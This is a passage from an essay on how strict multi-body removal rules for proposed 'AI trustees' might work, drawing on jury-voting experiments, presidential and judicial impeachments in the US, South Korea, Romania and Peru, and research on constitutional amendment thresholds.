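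Anderson, Holt and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts*, calculated what the theory of strategic voting predicts for 12 jurors, each with a private clue that is right 75% of the time. If every juror followed the clue, a unanimous jury would convict an innocent defendant about once in 17 million trials and acquit a guilty one 97% of the time. In the theory's equilibrium, a juror whose clue points to innocence still votes to convict 72% of the time. The jury then convicts 6% of innocent defendants and acquits 58% of guilty ones. Under a rule that requires ten votes out of 12, the predicted figures are 4% and 73%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that enlarging a unanimous jury does not reduce the rate of wrongful convictions to zero.

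The same incentive can arise between institutions. Under the all-three rule with error rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the judges' consent matters only if the states and citizens have both consented. If those two bodies decided honestly, and the trustee was at first as likely to be good as bad, the odds that the trustee is bad are still about 16 to one even when the judges' own evidence favours the trustee. Judges who think removing a good trustee is five times as harmful as failing to remove a bad one should therefore consent despite their evidence.

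The figure of 16 also appeared in the comparison between two of three and all three, because both calculations concern the case where two bodies favour removal and one does not. Members are tempted to override their evidence when the rule demands more agreement than they think the harms justify. A strict threshold may therefore give less protection than the binomial table suggests if the bodies do not share the designer's fear of wrongful removal.

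Laboratory subjects do vote this way, but the consequences are milder than the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) put people in groups of three or six, gave each person a private clue, and required either a majority or a unanimous vote for a decision that represented conviction. Some groups held a straw poll first. Under unanimity, 36% of those with a clue pointing to innocence voted to convict in groups of three, and 48% did in groups of six, according to Anderson and colleagues.

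When conviction required a unanimous vote, groups of three wrongly convicted 19% of the time and groups of six only 3%, although the theory predicted that larger groups would make this error more often. Guarnaschelli and colleagues also found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. They could account for both the individual votes and the verdicts with a version of game theory in which people sometimes make mistakes. One person who follows an innocent clue, or who errs towards acquittal, can stop a unanimous conviction, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person.

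Anderson and colleagues formed juries of 12 students and paid each student $4 for a correct verdict, $2 for acquitting a guilty defendant and nothing for convicting an innocent one. When the students voted at the same time, only 19% of those with a clue pointing to innocence voted to convict, compared with a predicted 72%. In 60 rounds under a unanimity rule, they convicted none of the defendants, guilty or innocent.

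These experiments suggest that failed removal is the bigger danger for trustees under a unanimity rule, even when members vote strategically. The stakes were a few dollars and the clues were coloured marbles, so the exact percentages should not carry over. Unlike the students, real institutions also do not know how reliable their evidence is. But Li and Suzuki (2015) found in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* that people still voted strategically when they were not told the odds, so ignorance of the error rates would not by itself solve the problem.

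### When the bodies vote in turn

Jurors in these models usually vote simultaneously, whereas institutions tend to act one after another, so later bodies could learn from earlier ones. Dekel and Piccione (2000) proved in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections* that under unanimity the order makes essentially no difference to the possible equilibria. A strategic voter already acts as if everyone else will say yes, so learning that they have doesn't change the last voter's decision.

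This proof does not require the voters to be alike or equally well informed, so it applies to a rule that states, judges and citizens must all agree. For rules short of unanimity, Dekel and Piccione need to assume that the voters are similar. If only two of the three bodies must agree, the last to vote may learn from which bodies have consented as well as from how many. For example, consent from judges who have questioned witnesses is more informative to the citizens than consent from governments with a grudge.

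In a laboratory experiment by Anderson and colleagues, voting in turn changed the results even under a unanimity rule. When students voted publicly in turn, 56% of those with a clue pointing to innocence voted to convict, compared with 19% when they voted simultaneously. When earlier votes outweighed a student's innocent clue, the student followed those votes in 87 of 105 cases. In one round, all 12 students voted to convict an innocent defendant, although eight of them had innocent clues.

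| Rule and order of voting | Rounds | Guilty convicted | Guilty acquitted | Innocent convicted | Innocent acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, at the same time | 60 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 39 |
| Unanimity, in turn | 100 | 17 | 35 | 4 | 44 |
| Ten of 12, at the same time | 60 | 2 | 30 | 0 | 28 |
| Ten of 12, in turn | 100 | 36 | 18 | 7 | 39 |

Voting in turn led these juries to convict more of the guilty, but also a few innocent people. It raised the share of correct verdicts from 50% to 75% under the ten-of-12 rule but brought no improvement under unanimity, where two-thirds of the guilty still went free.

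If institutions behave at all like these students, the body that votes first has more influence than a k-of-n rule formally gives it. An attacker could concentrate on that body and hope the others follow. Sealing the votes and opening them together would prevent this, but later bodies could no longer learn from earlier decisions, and every body would have to hear every case.

Unlike most of these subjects, institutions can explain themselves. Courts publish their reasons, and assemblies debate. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, about 90% of those who took part in a straw poll revealed their clue honestly, and when the poll was not tied, people voted with its result 83% of the time. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 1997) showed that if jurors can communicate, or if disagreement leads to a mistrial, then under some conditions they have no reason to vote against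 their evidence. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

How reassuring this is depends on the bodies' motives. Jurors who all want the right verdict have reason to share what they know, but a government that stands to gain from a trustee's removal has reason to exaggerate the evidence. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. A simple removal rule also lacks the protection of a mistrial. A hung jury can lead to a new trial, but if one of three bodies refuses consent, the trustee stays, at least until another vote or a renewal date. In this respect, removal resembles Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model more than a real criminal trial does.

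When capture is possible, a unanimous vote may also be a warning. In *When Consensus Acquits*, the political scientist Dewan analyses a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant in a capital case went free if every judge voted to convict. In his model, a captured court always convicts unanimously, whether or not the defendant is guilty, so a single dissent shows that the judges were free to disagree.

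Even a small risk of capture produces this effect. Take nine independent judges, each right 70% of the time, with a 1% chance that someone has captured the entire panel. By Dewan's formula, an 8–1 vote against a trustee is about 377 times as likely if the trustee is bad as if the trustee is good. A 9–0 vote is only about five times as likely, because most of the unanimous votes against good trustees come from captured panels.

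Copying the Sanhedrin's rule for AI trustees would be rash. Some misconduct is so plain that every honest judge would vote for removal, and that unanimity should not save the trustee. An attacker who knew the rule could also arrange for one judge to dissent, although Dewan argues that this would cost more than simple capture. A lopsided vote in a body whose members normally disagree might still justify an inquiry before the removal takes effect. Such an inquiry would not detect someone protecting a bad trustee, because blocking a removal never requires a unanimous vote. Under the all-three rule, a 5–4 vote for removal is enough to save the trustee, and the vote looks the same whether the four dissenting judges had honest doubts or took bribes.

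## What has happened when presidents and judges could be removed only by several bodies?

The probabilities in the previous section are based on invented error rates, but there are records of real impeachment votes. Many constitutions allow a president or judge to be removed only if two separate institutions agree.

### Many attempts, few removals

In a broad comparison of presidential impeachments published in 2021, legal scholars Tom Ginsburg, Aziz Huq and David Landau found at least 210 proposals to impeach a head of state between 1990 and 2018, aimed at 128 leaders in 61 countries. Parliaments passed an impeachment motion only 22 times and voted one down 20 times. Ten leaders lost office through impeachment, about one for every 21 proposals, and another nine left before the process was complete.

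International IDEA's *Removal of Presidents*, a guide for people who draft constitutions, lists cabinets, legislatures, high courts, medical boards and voters as institutions that can take part in removing a president. Ginsburg and colleagues found that removal usually involved two bodies. The lower house of the legislature most often makes the proposal. As of 2017, a court or constitutional council gave final approval in 61 constitutions, the lower house in 50, the upper house in 17, both houses in 17 and the voters in 12. Legislatures most often needed a two-thirds vote. Requiring three bodies to agree before removing an AI trustee would therefore involve more bodies than most countries need to remove a president.

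Ginsburg and colleagues also distinguished two purposes of impeachment. It can remove someone who has committed a serious wrong (the "bad actor" model) or end a crisis in which a leader can no longer govern (the "political reset" model). They found that many removals fit the second model better. Brazil's Congress removed President Dilma Rousseff in 2016 over an accounting manoeuvre that earlier governments had also used. Paraguay's Congress removed President Fernando Lugo in 2012 for poor performance, without accusing him of a crime. Both presidents were unpopular and had lost most of their allies. A successful removal typically needed an opposition majority in the legislature and some defectors from the president's own side.

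This makes the record hard to apply to AI trustees. Of the presidential and semi-presidential constitutions that address the question, 74% provide for a new election soon after a removal, so voters can correct a legislature that misjudged them. AI trustees have no voters who could make that correction. If several bodies could remove trustees as a political reset, they could dismiss one for being unpopular, as a trustee who delays a useful product may well be.

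A second body does not guarantee careful deliberation. In Paraguay, the lower house impeached President Lugo by 76 votes to 1, and the Senate removed him the next day by 39 to 4, after giving him two hours to present his defence. The same parties sat in both chambers, and nearly all of them had turned against him.

When the formal route to removal is too hard, opponents look for another. In 1997, Ecuador's Congress lacked the two-thirds majority it needed to impeach President Abdalá Bucaram. It instead voted 44 to 34 to declare him mentally incapacitated, which required only a simple majority, though he wasn't incapacitated by any reasonable definition. In Honduras, only the Supreme Court could remove a president, and only by convicting him of a crime. In 2009, after President Manuel Zelaya had lost most of his political support, soldiers put him on a plane to Costa Rica. Ginsburg and colleagues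 think the rigid legal process contributed to his ouster. A strict removal rule would protect AI trustees only if there were no easier rule to use instead, such as a power to declare a trustee unfit or to abolish the post.

Leaders have also attacked the bodies judging them. In 1991, President Ranasinghe Premadasa of Sri Lanka expelled members of his party who had backed a motion to impeach him, and under the constitution they lost their seats. Boris Yeltsin dissolved the Russian parliament in 1993 and stayed in power. An AI trustee with influence over the key-holders' budgets, appointments or access to information might be able to avoid removal by less obvious means.

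### The United States: one rule, two records

The US House of Representatives can impeach, or formally charge, an official by a simple majority, but the Senate needs two-thirds of the members present to convict. The Senate has tried three presidents in four trials and convicted none.

| Trial | Closest vote, for and against conviction | Votes needed | Would a simple majority have convicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
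| Andrew Johnson, 1868 | 35–19 | 36 | Yes |
| Bill Clinton, 1999 | 50–50 | 67 | No |
| Donald Trump, 2020 | 48–52 | 67 | No |
| Donald Trump, 2021 | 57–43 | 67 | Yes, but he had already left office |

Healy (2018) complains in *Indispensable Remedy* that the president, the official who can do the most harm, has "stronger job protection than virtually any other American." The two-thirds threshold for conviction accounts for less of that protection than one might expect. It kept only Johnson in office, by one vote. Clinton, and Trump in his first trial, would have survived even under a simple majority.

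Johnson's acquittal is also the hardest to explain by party loyalty. His opponents, the Republicans, held more than two-thirds of the Senate, but seven of them voted to acquit him. The main charge was that he had dismissed his secretary of war in breach of a statute that the Supreme Court later judged unconstitutional. On that charge, the threshold looks like protection against a wrongful removal. But the real reason many in Congress wanted Johnson removed was that he was obstructing federal law in the South after the Civil War, and someone who thinks this justified removal will conclude that the threshold kept him in office when he should have been removed.

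Party loyalty explains more of the other three trials. No Democrat voted to convict Clinton, who remained popular throughout. One Republican voted to convict Trump in 2020 and seven did in 2021, when some other Republicans argued that the Senate could not try a former president. Huq (2020), in *Post-Impeachment*, written in the week after Trump's first acquittal, looks for the cause in the Constitution's design rather than in party politics. The two explanations are compatible, because a design that lets elected politicians make the final decision also lets party loyalty decide the outcome.

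The same design has produced a very different record for judges. By 2021 the House had impeached fifteen federal judges. The Senate convicted eight of them and acquitted four, and the other three resigned before a verdict. Ginsburg and colleagues counted twenty officials impeached by the House, and the Senate convicted only these eight judges. The most recent was Thomas Porteous, a Louisiana judge convicted in 2010.

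Under the same rules, the Senate convicted two-thirds of the judges it reached a verdict on and none of the presidents. One reason is that some of the judges already had criminal convictions when the House impeached them, which left senators little to argue about. Another is that parties have much less to lose when a judge is removed. An AI trustee would be like a judge in having no party or electorate, but the power at stake would be closer to a president's. If a fight over removing a trustee were mainly about that power, the presidential record would be the better guide.

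A second body can also decline to hear a case. In 2024 the House impeached Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary of homeland security, by a single vote, and the Senate dismissed the charges without a trial. Ginsburg and colleagues suggest that the Senate's high threshold encourages such impeachments, because members of the House can please their supporters by proposing one while confident that the Senate won't convict. The first body's consent is then weaker evidence against the accused, which is a problem for any rule under which later bodies are supposed to learn from earlier ones.

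The four trials also leave out Richard Nixon, the one president whom the impeachment process drove from office. He resigned in 1974, when it had become clear that he would lose in both chambers. A removal rule can work without a final vote if the official expects to lose and wants to avoid the humiliation. An AI trustee would not necessarily resign in the same position.

### South Korea: an assembly and a court

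South Korea's rule is closer to the proposals for AI because its two bodies, a legislature and a court, are different in kind. If two-thirds of the National Assembly votes to impeach a president, the president is suspended immediately. Six of the nine Constitutional Court judges must then agree to remove the president. The Assembly has impeached three presidents. The figures for how long the court took come from Hong, in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*.

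| President | Assembly vote, for and against | Days until the court ruled | Court's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roh Moo-hyun, 2004 | 193–2 | 63 | Reinstated; the judges' individual votes are secret |
| Park Geun-hye, 2016–17 | 234–56 | 91 | Removed, 8–0 |
| Yoon Suk Yeol, 2024–25 | 204–85 | 111 | Removed, 8–0 |

President Roh Moo-hyun of South Korea had publicly supported a political party shortly before an election and proposed a referendum on whether he should stay in office. In the *Impeachment of the President (Roh Moo-hyun) Case* (2004), the Constitutional Court of Korea found that he had broken the law on both counts, but it reinstated him because it held that only a "grave" violation could justify removal. To decide whether a violation was grave, the court weighed its damage to the constitutional order against the effects of removing an elected president. Lin, in *Court in a Political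 Conflict*, calls this the first time a court had reinstated a president impeached by a legislature.

While the case was before the court, a parliamentary election gave Roh's party a narrow majority. The judges did not cite the election as their reason, but removing a president whose party had just won would have been awkward for them. The court ruled two months after the Assembly voted, when political conditions had changed, so its refusal to remove him does not clearly show that an independent panel would have disagreed with the Assembly at the start.

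Park had let a private confidante read secret documents and had helped her extract money from large companies. More than 60 members of Park's party voted to impeach her, according to JURIST's *South Korea lawmakers vote to impeach President Park Geun-hye* (2016). Verfassungsblog's *Impeaching Remnants of the Authoritarian Past* (2017) puts the number at about half the party and reports that her approval rating had fallen below 5%. The court held 17 public hearings and heard 26 witnesses. It rejected some charges but found that she had repeatedly abused her office for private ends.

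A unanimous verdict is suspect in Dewan's model of captured courts, but the details of Park's case make it less likely that her opponents had captured the court. The Asan Institute's *Impeachment Ruling* notes that Park had appointed two of the eight judges who removed her. A criminal court later convicted her too. Of the impeachments discussed here, hers comes closest to a removal that both sides accepted as correct.

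Yoon declared martial law on December 3, 2024, and sent soldiers to the Assembly, whose members voted to end it within hours. The first attempt to impeach him failed four days later because nearly all of his party's members stayed away, leaving only 195 members taking part, five short of the 200 needed. A week later, twelve of his party's members joined the opposition and the motion passed with four votes to spare. The Constitutional Court examined 16 witnesses and removed him in April 2025. ICONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* notes that the judges wrote separately on points of procedure but that none dissented on the merits.

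The court judged the Assembly's impeachments for itself. Eleven days before it removed Yoon, it reinstated the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, whom the Assembly had impeached in December. Only one of the eight judges voted to remove Han. By Hong's count, the opposition had begun 22 impeachments of Yoon's officials, so a court that deferred to the Assembly could have removed much of the government.

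The Korean bodies answer different questions. The Assembly makes a political accusation, and the court decides whether the law allows removal. In Roh's case, the judges held that they could not consider incompetence or mistaken policies. If an AI trustee honestly but disastrously misjudged the safety of a new model, judges who applied the Korean standard would have to refuse consent to removal, however many states and citizens wanted the trustee gone. The binomial calculations also fit a rule like Korea's poorly, because they assume that each body gives a separate opinion on the same question.

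### How empty seats nearly saved Yoon

When Yoon declared martial law, three of the court's nine seats were empty. Three judges' terms had ended in October 2024, and the Assembly was due to choose their successors. By custom, the two largest parties each pick one judge and negotiate over the third. The Korea Times' *3 Constitutional Court justices to retire, sparking fears of operational paralysis* (2024) reported that the opposition Democratic Party would not follow this custom. By law, the court needed at least seven judges present to hear a case, so the vacancies threatened to shut it down.

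A chance request allowed the court to keep hearing cases. Lee Jin-sook, the head of the broadcasting regulator, was facing her own impeachment trial and asked the court to suspend the seven-judge rule. The court agreed on October 14, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Grants Injunction in Favor of Broadcasting Commissioner Lee Jin-sook*. Without the suspension, Yoon's trial could not have begun in December, when the court had only six judges, according to ICONnect's *Symposium on South Korea's Martial Law Declaration*.

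Removing him still took six votes, so each of the six remaining judges had a veto. The Korea Times (2024) reported that December that the judges also disagreed about whether six of them could properly decide such a case.

The parties now switched positions on filling the vacant seats. The opposition, which had been slow to fill them, chose three judges as quickly as it could, while Yoon's party argued that an acting president should not appoint them. Kendrick, in *South Korean president's removal slows down over court vacancies*, described this as a fight to slow Yoon's removal. Han, then acting president, refused to appoint any of the three until the parties agreed, and the Assembly impeached him the next day. His replacement, Choi Sang-mok, appointed two and held back the third.

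*Constitutional Court Appointments and Acting Presidents in South Korea* (Won, 2025) reports that in February the court ruled unanimously that Choi had violated the Assembly's right to choose judges. He still did not make the appointment, so the court was one judge short when it decided Yoon's case on April 4. Two more judges were due to leave on April 18. If the court had decided two weeks later, with no new appointments, each remaining judge would again have had a veto.

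The panel of judges in the three-body example has the same size and threshold as the Korean court, so the effect of vacancies is easy to calculate. The last column below uses the earlier assumption that each judge has a 0.3 probability of failing to vote against a bad trustee.

| Judges in office | Votes needed to remove | Judges who can save the trustee | Probability that a bad trustee stays |
|---|---|---|---|
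| 9 | 6 | 4 | 27% |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 45% |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 88% |

A government, company or trustee with a say in who joins the panel could produce this effect by delaying some appointments. It could protect a bad trustee this way without bribing a judge or taking a public position on the case. Delay would be especially easy for an international panel, because each appointment might need the agreement of many states.

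### Romania: removal fails for lack of voters

In Romania, the two chambers of parliament, sitting together, can suspend the president by a majority vote, and a referendum then decides whether to remove him. Parliament suspended Traian Băsescu twice. In 2007, about three-quarters of those who voted wanted him to stay. In 2012, nearly nine in ten voted to remove him, but he stayed in office because turnout was below the 50 percent required for the referendum to be valid.

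Băsescu stayed in office because the referendum was valid only if at least half of the registered voters took part, and turnout was about 46%. The governing coalition had tried to drop this requirement shortly before the vote, but the Constitutional Court kept it. Băsescu's supporters then urged people to boycott the referendum.

The boycott worked because removal required half the electorate to vote, so Băsescu's supporters helped him more by staying at home than by voting for him. About 40% of the electorate voted for removal and roughly 6% cast other ballots. If another 4% had turned out and voted for Băsescu, turnout would have reached half and he would have lost heavily.

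It is hard to say whether the rule protected Băsescu from a hostile parliament or overrode the voters. The turnout requirement stopped a parliamentary majority from removing a president when only two-fifths of the electorate had voted for removal. But low turnout in July could also reflect holidays, emigration or lack of interest, all of which help the president under the rule.

In the three-body example, an absence has the same effect as a vote against removal, so nobody gains by staying away instead of voting no. But if removal requires a minimum turnout and a simple majority of the votes cast, a vote to keep the trustee can cause the trustee's removal.

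### Peru: one chamber acting alone

Until July 2026, Peru's Congress had a single chamber of 130 members. With 87 votes, or two-thirds, it could declare the presidency vacant for "permanent moral incapacity", a phrase the constitution does not define. South Korea's Assembly needs the same share to impeach a president, but in Peru no court or second chamber had to agree.

Peru's President Pedro Pablo Kuczynski resigned in 2018 just before a removal vote he expected to lose. Congress removed Martín Vizcarra in November 2020 with 105 votes, less than two months after he survived an earlier motion. It removed Pedro Castillo in December 2022 with 101 votes and Dina Boluarte in October 2025 with no votes against. Her successor, José Jerí, lasted about four months. He held the presidency because he was the head of Congress, so in February 2026 Congress removed him by censure, which needed only a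 simple majority.

These cases show that letting a single body remove a leader is both dangerous and useful. Vizcarra's removal set off huge protests in which two people died, and his successor resigned after five days. Congress removed Castillo the same day he announced that he was dissolving it and would rule by decree. Yoon also tried to overpower a legislature, but he kept his powers for 11 days after declaring martial law and formally remained in office for 122. If a trustee began to misuse a powerful AI system, 11 days might be far too long, but a body that can act in an afternoon can also remove a good trustee that quickly.

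Peru's turnover had causes besides its single chamber. Its parties are weak and numerous, several of its presidents had few allies in Congress, and the ground for removal is unusually vague. Before the last change of government, La Nación asked in *¿Sobrevivirá el futuro presidente de Perú al todopoderoso Congreso?* (2026) whether the next president would survive an "all-powerful" Congress, and Congress's power had political as well as legal causes.

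Peru's voters rejected a second chamber in a 2018 referendum, but Congress has since restored one, and the new deputies and senators took office on July 24, 2026, according to Crónica Viva's *Perú retornó a bicameralidad con pésimos tropiezos en Congreso* (2026). Correo's *Senado tendrá rol clave en el control político* (2026) describes some powers over the executive as exclusive to one chamber and others as shared. The constitutional lawyer Ernesto Blume explained in Bethel Noticias' *¿SE PUEDE VACAR A KEIKO FUJIMORI CON LA BICAMERALIDAD?* (2026) that the Chamber of Deputies now investigates a proposal to declare the presidency vacant and the Senate decides on it.

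This amounts to two keys only if the deputies can end a case by refusing to send it on, which would give a president two chances to survive. Otherwise, the main change is that a smaller body decides. The Senate has only 60 members, so if it also needs a two-thirds vote, 21 senators can block a removal, compared with 44 members of Congress under the old rule. Blocking a removal would then be easier even if the deputies can't end a case.

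In the Senate's first days, the party of the new president, Keiko Fujimori, won control of the chamber's leadership because someone deliberately spoiled a single ballot. *Fujimorismo toma el Senado, gracias a una traición* (Alva, 2026) reports that two senators had not shown their ballots, despite an earlier agreement to do so. Secret ballots make it harder for a briber to check a vote, but here they also made it harder for allies to check one. The Senate also elects the judges of the Constitutional Tribunal (Muñoz, 2026, *Cámara de Senadores vuelve luego de más de 20 años*), so adding that court as a further key would not add a fully separate one.

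### What a few selected cases can tell us

| Officials | Rule | Attempts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidents | House majority, then two-thirds of the Senate | Four trials | No convictions; Nixon resigned before the House voted |
| US federal judges, to 2021 | Same | 15 impeached | Eight removed, four acquitted, three resigned |
| South Korean presidents | Two-thirds of the Assembly, then six of nine judges | Three impeached | Two removed, one reinstated |
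| Romania's President Băsescu | Majority of parliament, then a referendum | Two suspensions | Stayed both times, in 2012 because of low turnout |
| Peruvian presidents, 2018 to July 2026 | Two-thirds of a single chamber | Several motions | Three removed; one resigned before a vote; one ousted by censure |
| Peruvian presidents since July 2026 | Deputies investigate, Senate decides | Rule only months old | Too early to judge |

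There have been too few cases to estimate reliable rates. If the Senate were as likely to convict a president as to acquit, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance of four acquittals in a row. South Korea's two removals out of three cases are compatible with almost any underlying rate.

The cases are also a selected group. A legislature that expects to lose in the second body may never vote, and an official who expects to lose may resign. An official who fears removal may behave better from the start, so a rule that works very well might produce no cases for this table. Ginsburg and colleagues add that countries choose their own rules. A country with bitter party conflict may adopt a strict rule because of that conflict, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the rule from those of the conflict.

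Calculating the rates of wrongful and failed removal requires knowing which presidents deserved to be removed, which even a complete list of outcomes would not show. Park's case is fairly clear, but people still disagree about Johnson, Rousseff and Băsescu. Impeachment records therefore cannot be used to confirm or correct the error rates of 0.1 and 0.3 assumed in the earlier calculations.

The cases are better evidence about how a removal rule can fail, because a single example proves that a failure is possible, even if it doesn't show much about how often to expect it. South Korea's court nearly lost its ability to remove a president because politicians left seats on it empty, and Romania's referendum on removing its president failed because too few people voted. Neither failure required changing a judge's or a voter's mind about the president, and an AI trustee's allies could try to cause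 either one.

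## What do constitutional amendment rules show about very high thresholds?

Impeachments of presidents are too rare to show how much a strict rule matters. Constitutional amendments are much more common, and the rules for making them often require both large majorities and the agreement of several bodies. Political scientists have therefore compared these rules across many countries, though they disagree about the results.

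### How Article V works

Article V of the US Constitution separates proposing an amendment from ratifying it. Congress can propose one by a two-thirds vote in both the House and the Senate, or the legislatures of two-thirds of the states, now 34 of 50, can require Congress to call a convention to propose amendments. Three-quarters of the states, or 38, must then ratify the proposal. Congress decides whether state legislatures or specially elected state conventions vote on ratification, as the National Constitution Center's *Briefing Doc. Article V* explains.

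The convention route means that Congress cannot block every amendment it dislikes. If only one body can open a removal case, that body can block any case it dislikes, so a second way to open one would help. But the states have never used the convention route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposals to Amend the U.S. Constitution* (2024). One reason may be fear of a "runaway convention" that would misuse its powers.

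Members of Congress have proposed more than 11,000 amendments, by the count of the National Archives' Prologue Magazine, and the states have ratified 27. That is about one in 400, but many of the proposals were repeats, or gestures that nobody expected to succeed. Congress approved only 33, so nearly all the failures came at the first stage. Congress has little reason to spend time on an amendment that the states will reject, so the states' high approval rate doesn't mean that their three-quarters threshold is easy to meet.

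Thirteen states can block an amendment by rejecting it or never voting on it. At the 2020 census, the 13 least populous states had 14.6 million people, or 4.4% of the population of the 50 states. President Franklin Roosevelt complained in 1937 that 13 states with 5% of the voting population could defeat the other 35.

A block by the 13 smallest states is an extreme case. They include Vermont and Wyoming, which seldom agree about politics, so a real blocking group would usually contain more people. The 38 least populous states have only about 40% of the population but could ratify an amendment together, so the number of states required does not measure how many people must agree.

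### One government can block a change to the UN Charter

The United Nations Charter has an even stricter rule. Article 108, in the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*, requires two-thirds of the General Assembly to adopt an amendment and two-thirds of the member states to then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The UN has 193 members, so an amendment needs 129 ratifications, but any one of the five can stop it.

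| Rule | Approvals needed | Blocking group with the fewest people | Approximate share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article V, ratification | 38 of 50 states | The 13 least populous states | 4.4% of the US |
| Article 108, ratification | 129 of 193 states, including the permanent five | France alone | 0.8% of the world |
| Assembly in the three-body example | 129 of 193 states | The 65 least populous states | 1% of the world |

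Amendments to the UN Charter have taken effect on only three dates, in 1965, 1968 and 1973. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*, they enlarged the Security Council from 11 members to 15 and the Economic and Social Council from 18 to 27 and then to 54, and adjusted some voting rules to match. None removed a permanent member's veto.

A veto does not always prevent change. When the UN General Assembly voted in December 1963 to enlarge the Security Council, only one of the five permanent members voted in favour, but all five had ratified the change by August 1965. The change left their vetoes intact, and refusing would have offended the many newly independent states that wanted seats. A body whose agreement is needed to remove an AI trustee might similarly give way if it only mildly preferred to keep the trustee, but probably not if the trustee protected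 its vital interests.

### Do stricter rules lead to fewer amendments?

*Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (Lutz, 1994) examined every amendment to the constitutions of the 50 US states since 1776 and checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. Lutz found that amendments were more frequent when a constitution was long and less frequent when the amendment procedure was difficult. An equation combining the two factors gave rates close to those he observed across countries.

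*Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), by Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, challenges the importance of formal rules. Ginsburg and Melton found that researchers' measures of how hard constitutions are to amend were often inconsistent. In their own analysis of 790 current and past constitutions, none of the variables describing the formal rules had a statistically significant effect on amendment. "Amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable, was a better predictor. They measured it by how often a country had amended its previous constitution.

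In the American case, this measure may reflect a strict amendment rule more than American attitudes. The previous US constitution, the Articles of Confederation, was never amended, as *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes, so the country's amendment culture looks completely rigid. But an amendment to the Articles needed the approval of every state legislature.

Tsebelis made a more general version of this objection in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (2021). A country's past rate of amendment depends partly on its amendment rules, so a statistical model that includes the past rate can hide the rules' effect. He also objected that the 790 constitutions included those of dictatorships, whose rulers can ignore the text.

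Tsebelis studied 94 democracies and gave each a rigidity score, which is roughly the sum of the approval thresholds in its elected bodies. In Greece, for example, one parliament must approve an amendment by three-fifths and another by a simple majority, with an election in between, so the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. He also adjusted for details such as how differently parties were represented in two chambers. A rigidity score one standard deviation higher was associated with an amendment frequency about a third of a standard deviation lower.

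That effect is modest. Rigidity alone accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how often countries amend their constitutions. Strict rules reliably make amendments rare, but loose rules don't ensure that they are common. India and Spain have similarly flexible rules by this measure, but India has amended its constitution more than ten times as often.

Tsebelis later extended the test to 103 democracies in *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*. His estimates imply that in a country of average rigidity, also requiring a simple majority in another elected body would lengthen the typical gap between amendments from about four years to about nine. For fundamental amendments, which transform some part of the constitution, the gap would grow from about 26 years to about a century. The estimate for fundamental amendments is very uncertain, but they are probably the closer comparison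 because removing an AI trustee would be a major decision.

This research supports the claim that very strict removal rules would produce few removals. It gives less support to the fear that a looser rule would lead to constant removals, because that also depends on how much people want them. Peru has had both a loose rule and strong demand, and its Congress has removed several presidents in recent years.

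Countries also tend to choose between adding bodies and raising thresholds. Tsebelis reports that 89% of countries where only one body must approve an amendment require at least a two-thirds majority, compared with 63% where two bodies must approve and 52% where three must. Australia, Denmark and Ireland are among the countries that require simple majorities from three bodies.

If judges and citizens counted like elected bodies, the version of the three-body example that requires all three to agree would score 0.67 + 0.67 + 0.60, or about 1.93. The highest score among the 94 democracies was 1.51. A designer who wants three dissimilar bodies to agree could lower the threshold within each body and still have a strict rule.

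### How change finds other routes

The US Constitution is hard to amend, but its effect has changed much more than its text. In 1919 supporters of a national ban on alcohol secured the Eighteenth Amendment. Congress later banned marijuana by ordinary law. No new amendment had given it that power, but judges had come to read its existing power over interstate commerce more broadly, and the Supreme Court upheld its authority to do so. An essay in Law & Liberty uses this contrast to illustrate how far Americans had moved away from formal amendment.

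Court decisions can also make a formal amendment seem unnecessary. In 1972, Congress proposed the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equal rights regardless of sex, but too few states ratified it before the deadline. Law & Liberty's *The Price of an Unchanging Constitution* attributes this partly to the difficulty of amending the Constitution and partly to Supreme Court decisions that made it harder to argue that the amendment would change much.

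Making formal amendment very difficult may push change into the courts, but change through the courts may also discourage formal amendment. Another essay in Law & Liberty argues that people will not work for a new text if they expect creative judges to reinterpret it. Contiades and Fotiadou, in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016), consider it far from clear that harder formal amendment leads to more informal change.

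There is good reason to expect strict amendment rules to strengthen judges, though. Politicians who dislike a court's reading of the constitution can overrule it by amendment only if they meet the threshold, so Tsebelis argues that a stricter rule gives judges more freedom. He cites a study of Italy's Constitutional Court from 1956 to 1992, which found that the court challenged laws more often when the parties needed for an amendment were further apart.

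The body that interprets a removal rule would gain power in the same way. In the three-body example, the judges already have one vote on removal. If they also decide what counts as a serious breach, or whether an absent member counts towards the threshold, the other two bodies could correct them only by changing the rule. If that change needs the judges' consent, the judges could block the correction of their own mistakes.

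Even the rules for counting votes can change without an amendment. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for major Security Council decisions, which seems to mean that all five must vote yes. In practice, an abstention by a permanent member does not block a decision, and the International Court of Justice accepted this in 1971. A similar practice could turn a requirement that all members agree into a requirement that all those voting agree, which would make removing an AI trustee easier.

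These routes weaken the protection that a strict removal rule gives a good trustee, because they take away the trustee's power without removing the trustee from office. A company that cannot dismiss the trustee might move its most capable model to an affiliate outside the trustee's control, and a court might decide that authority over releasing a model does not cover its use inside the company.

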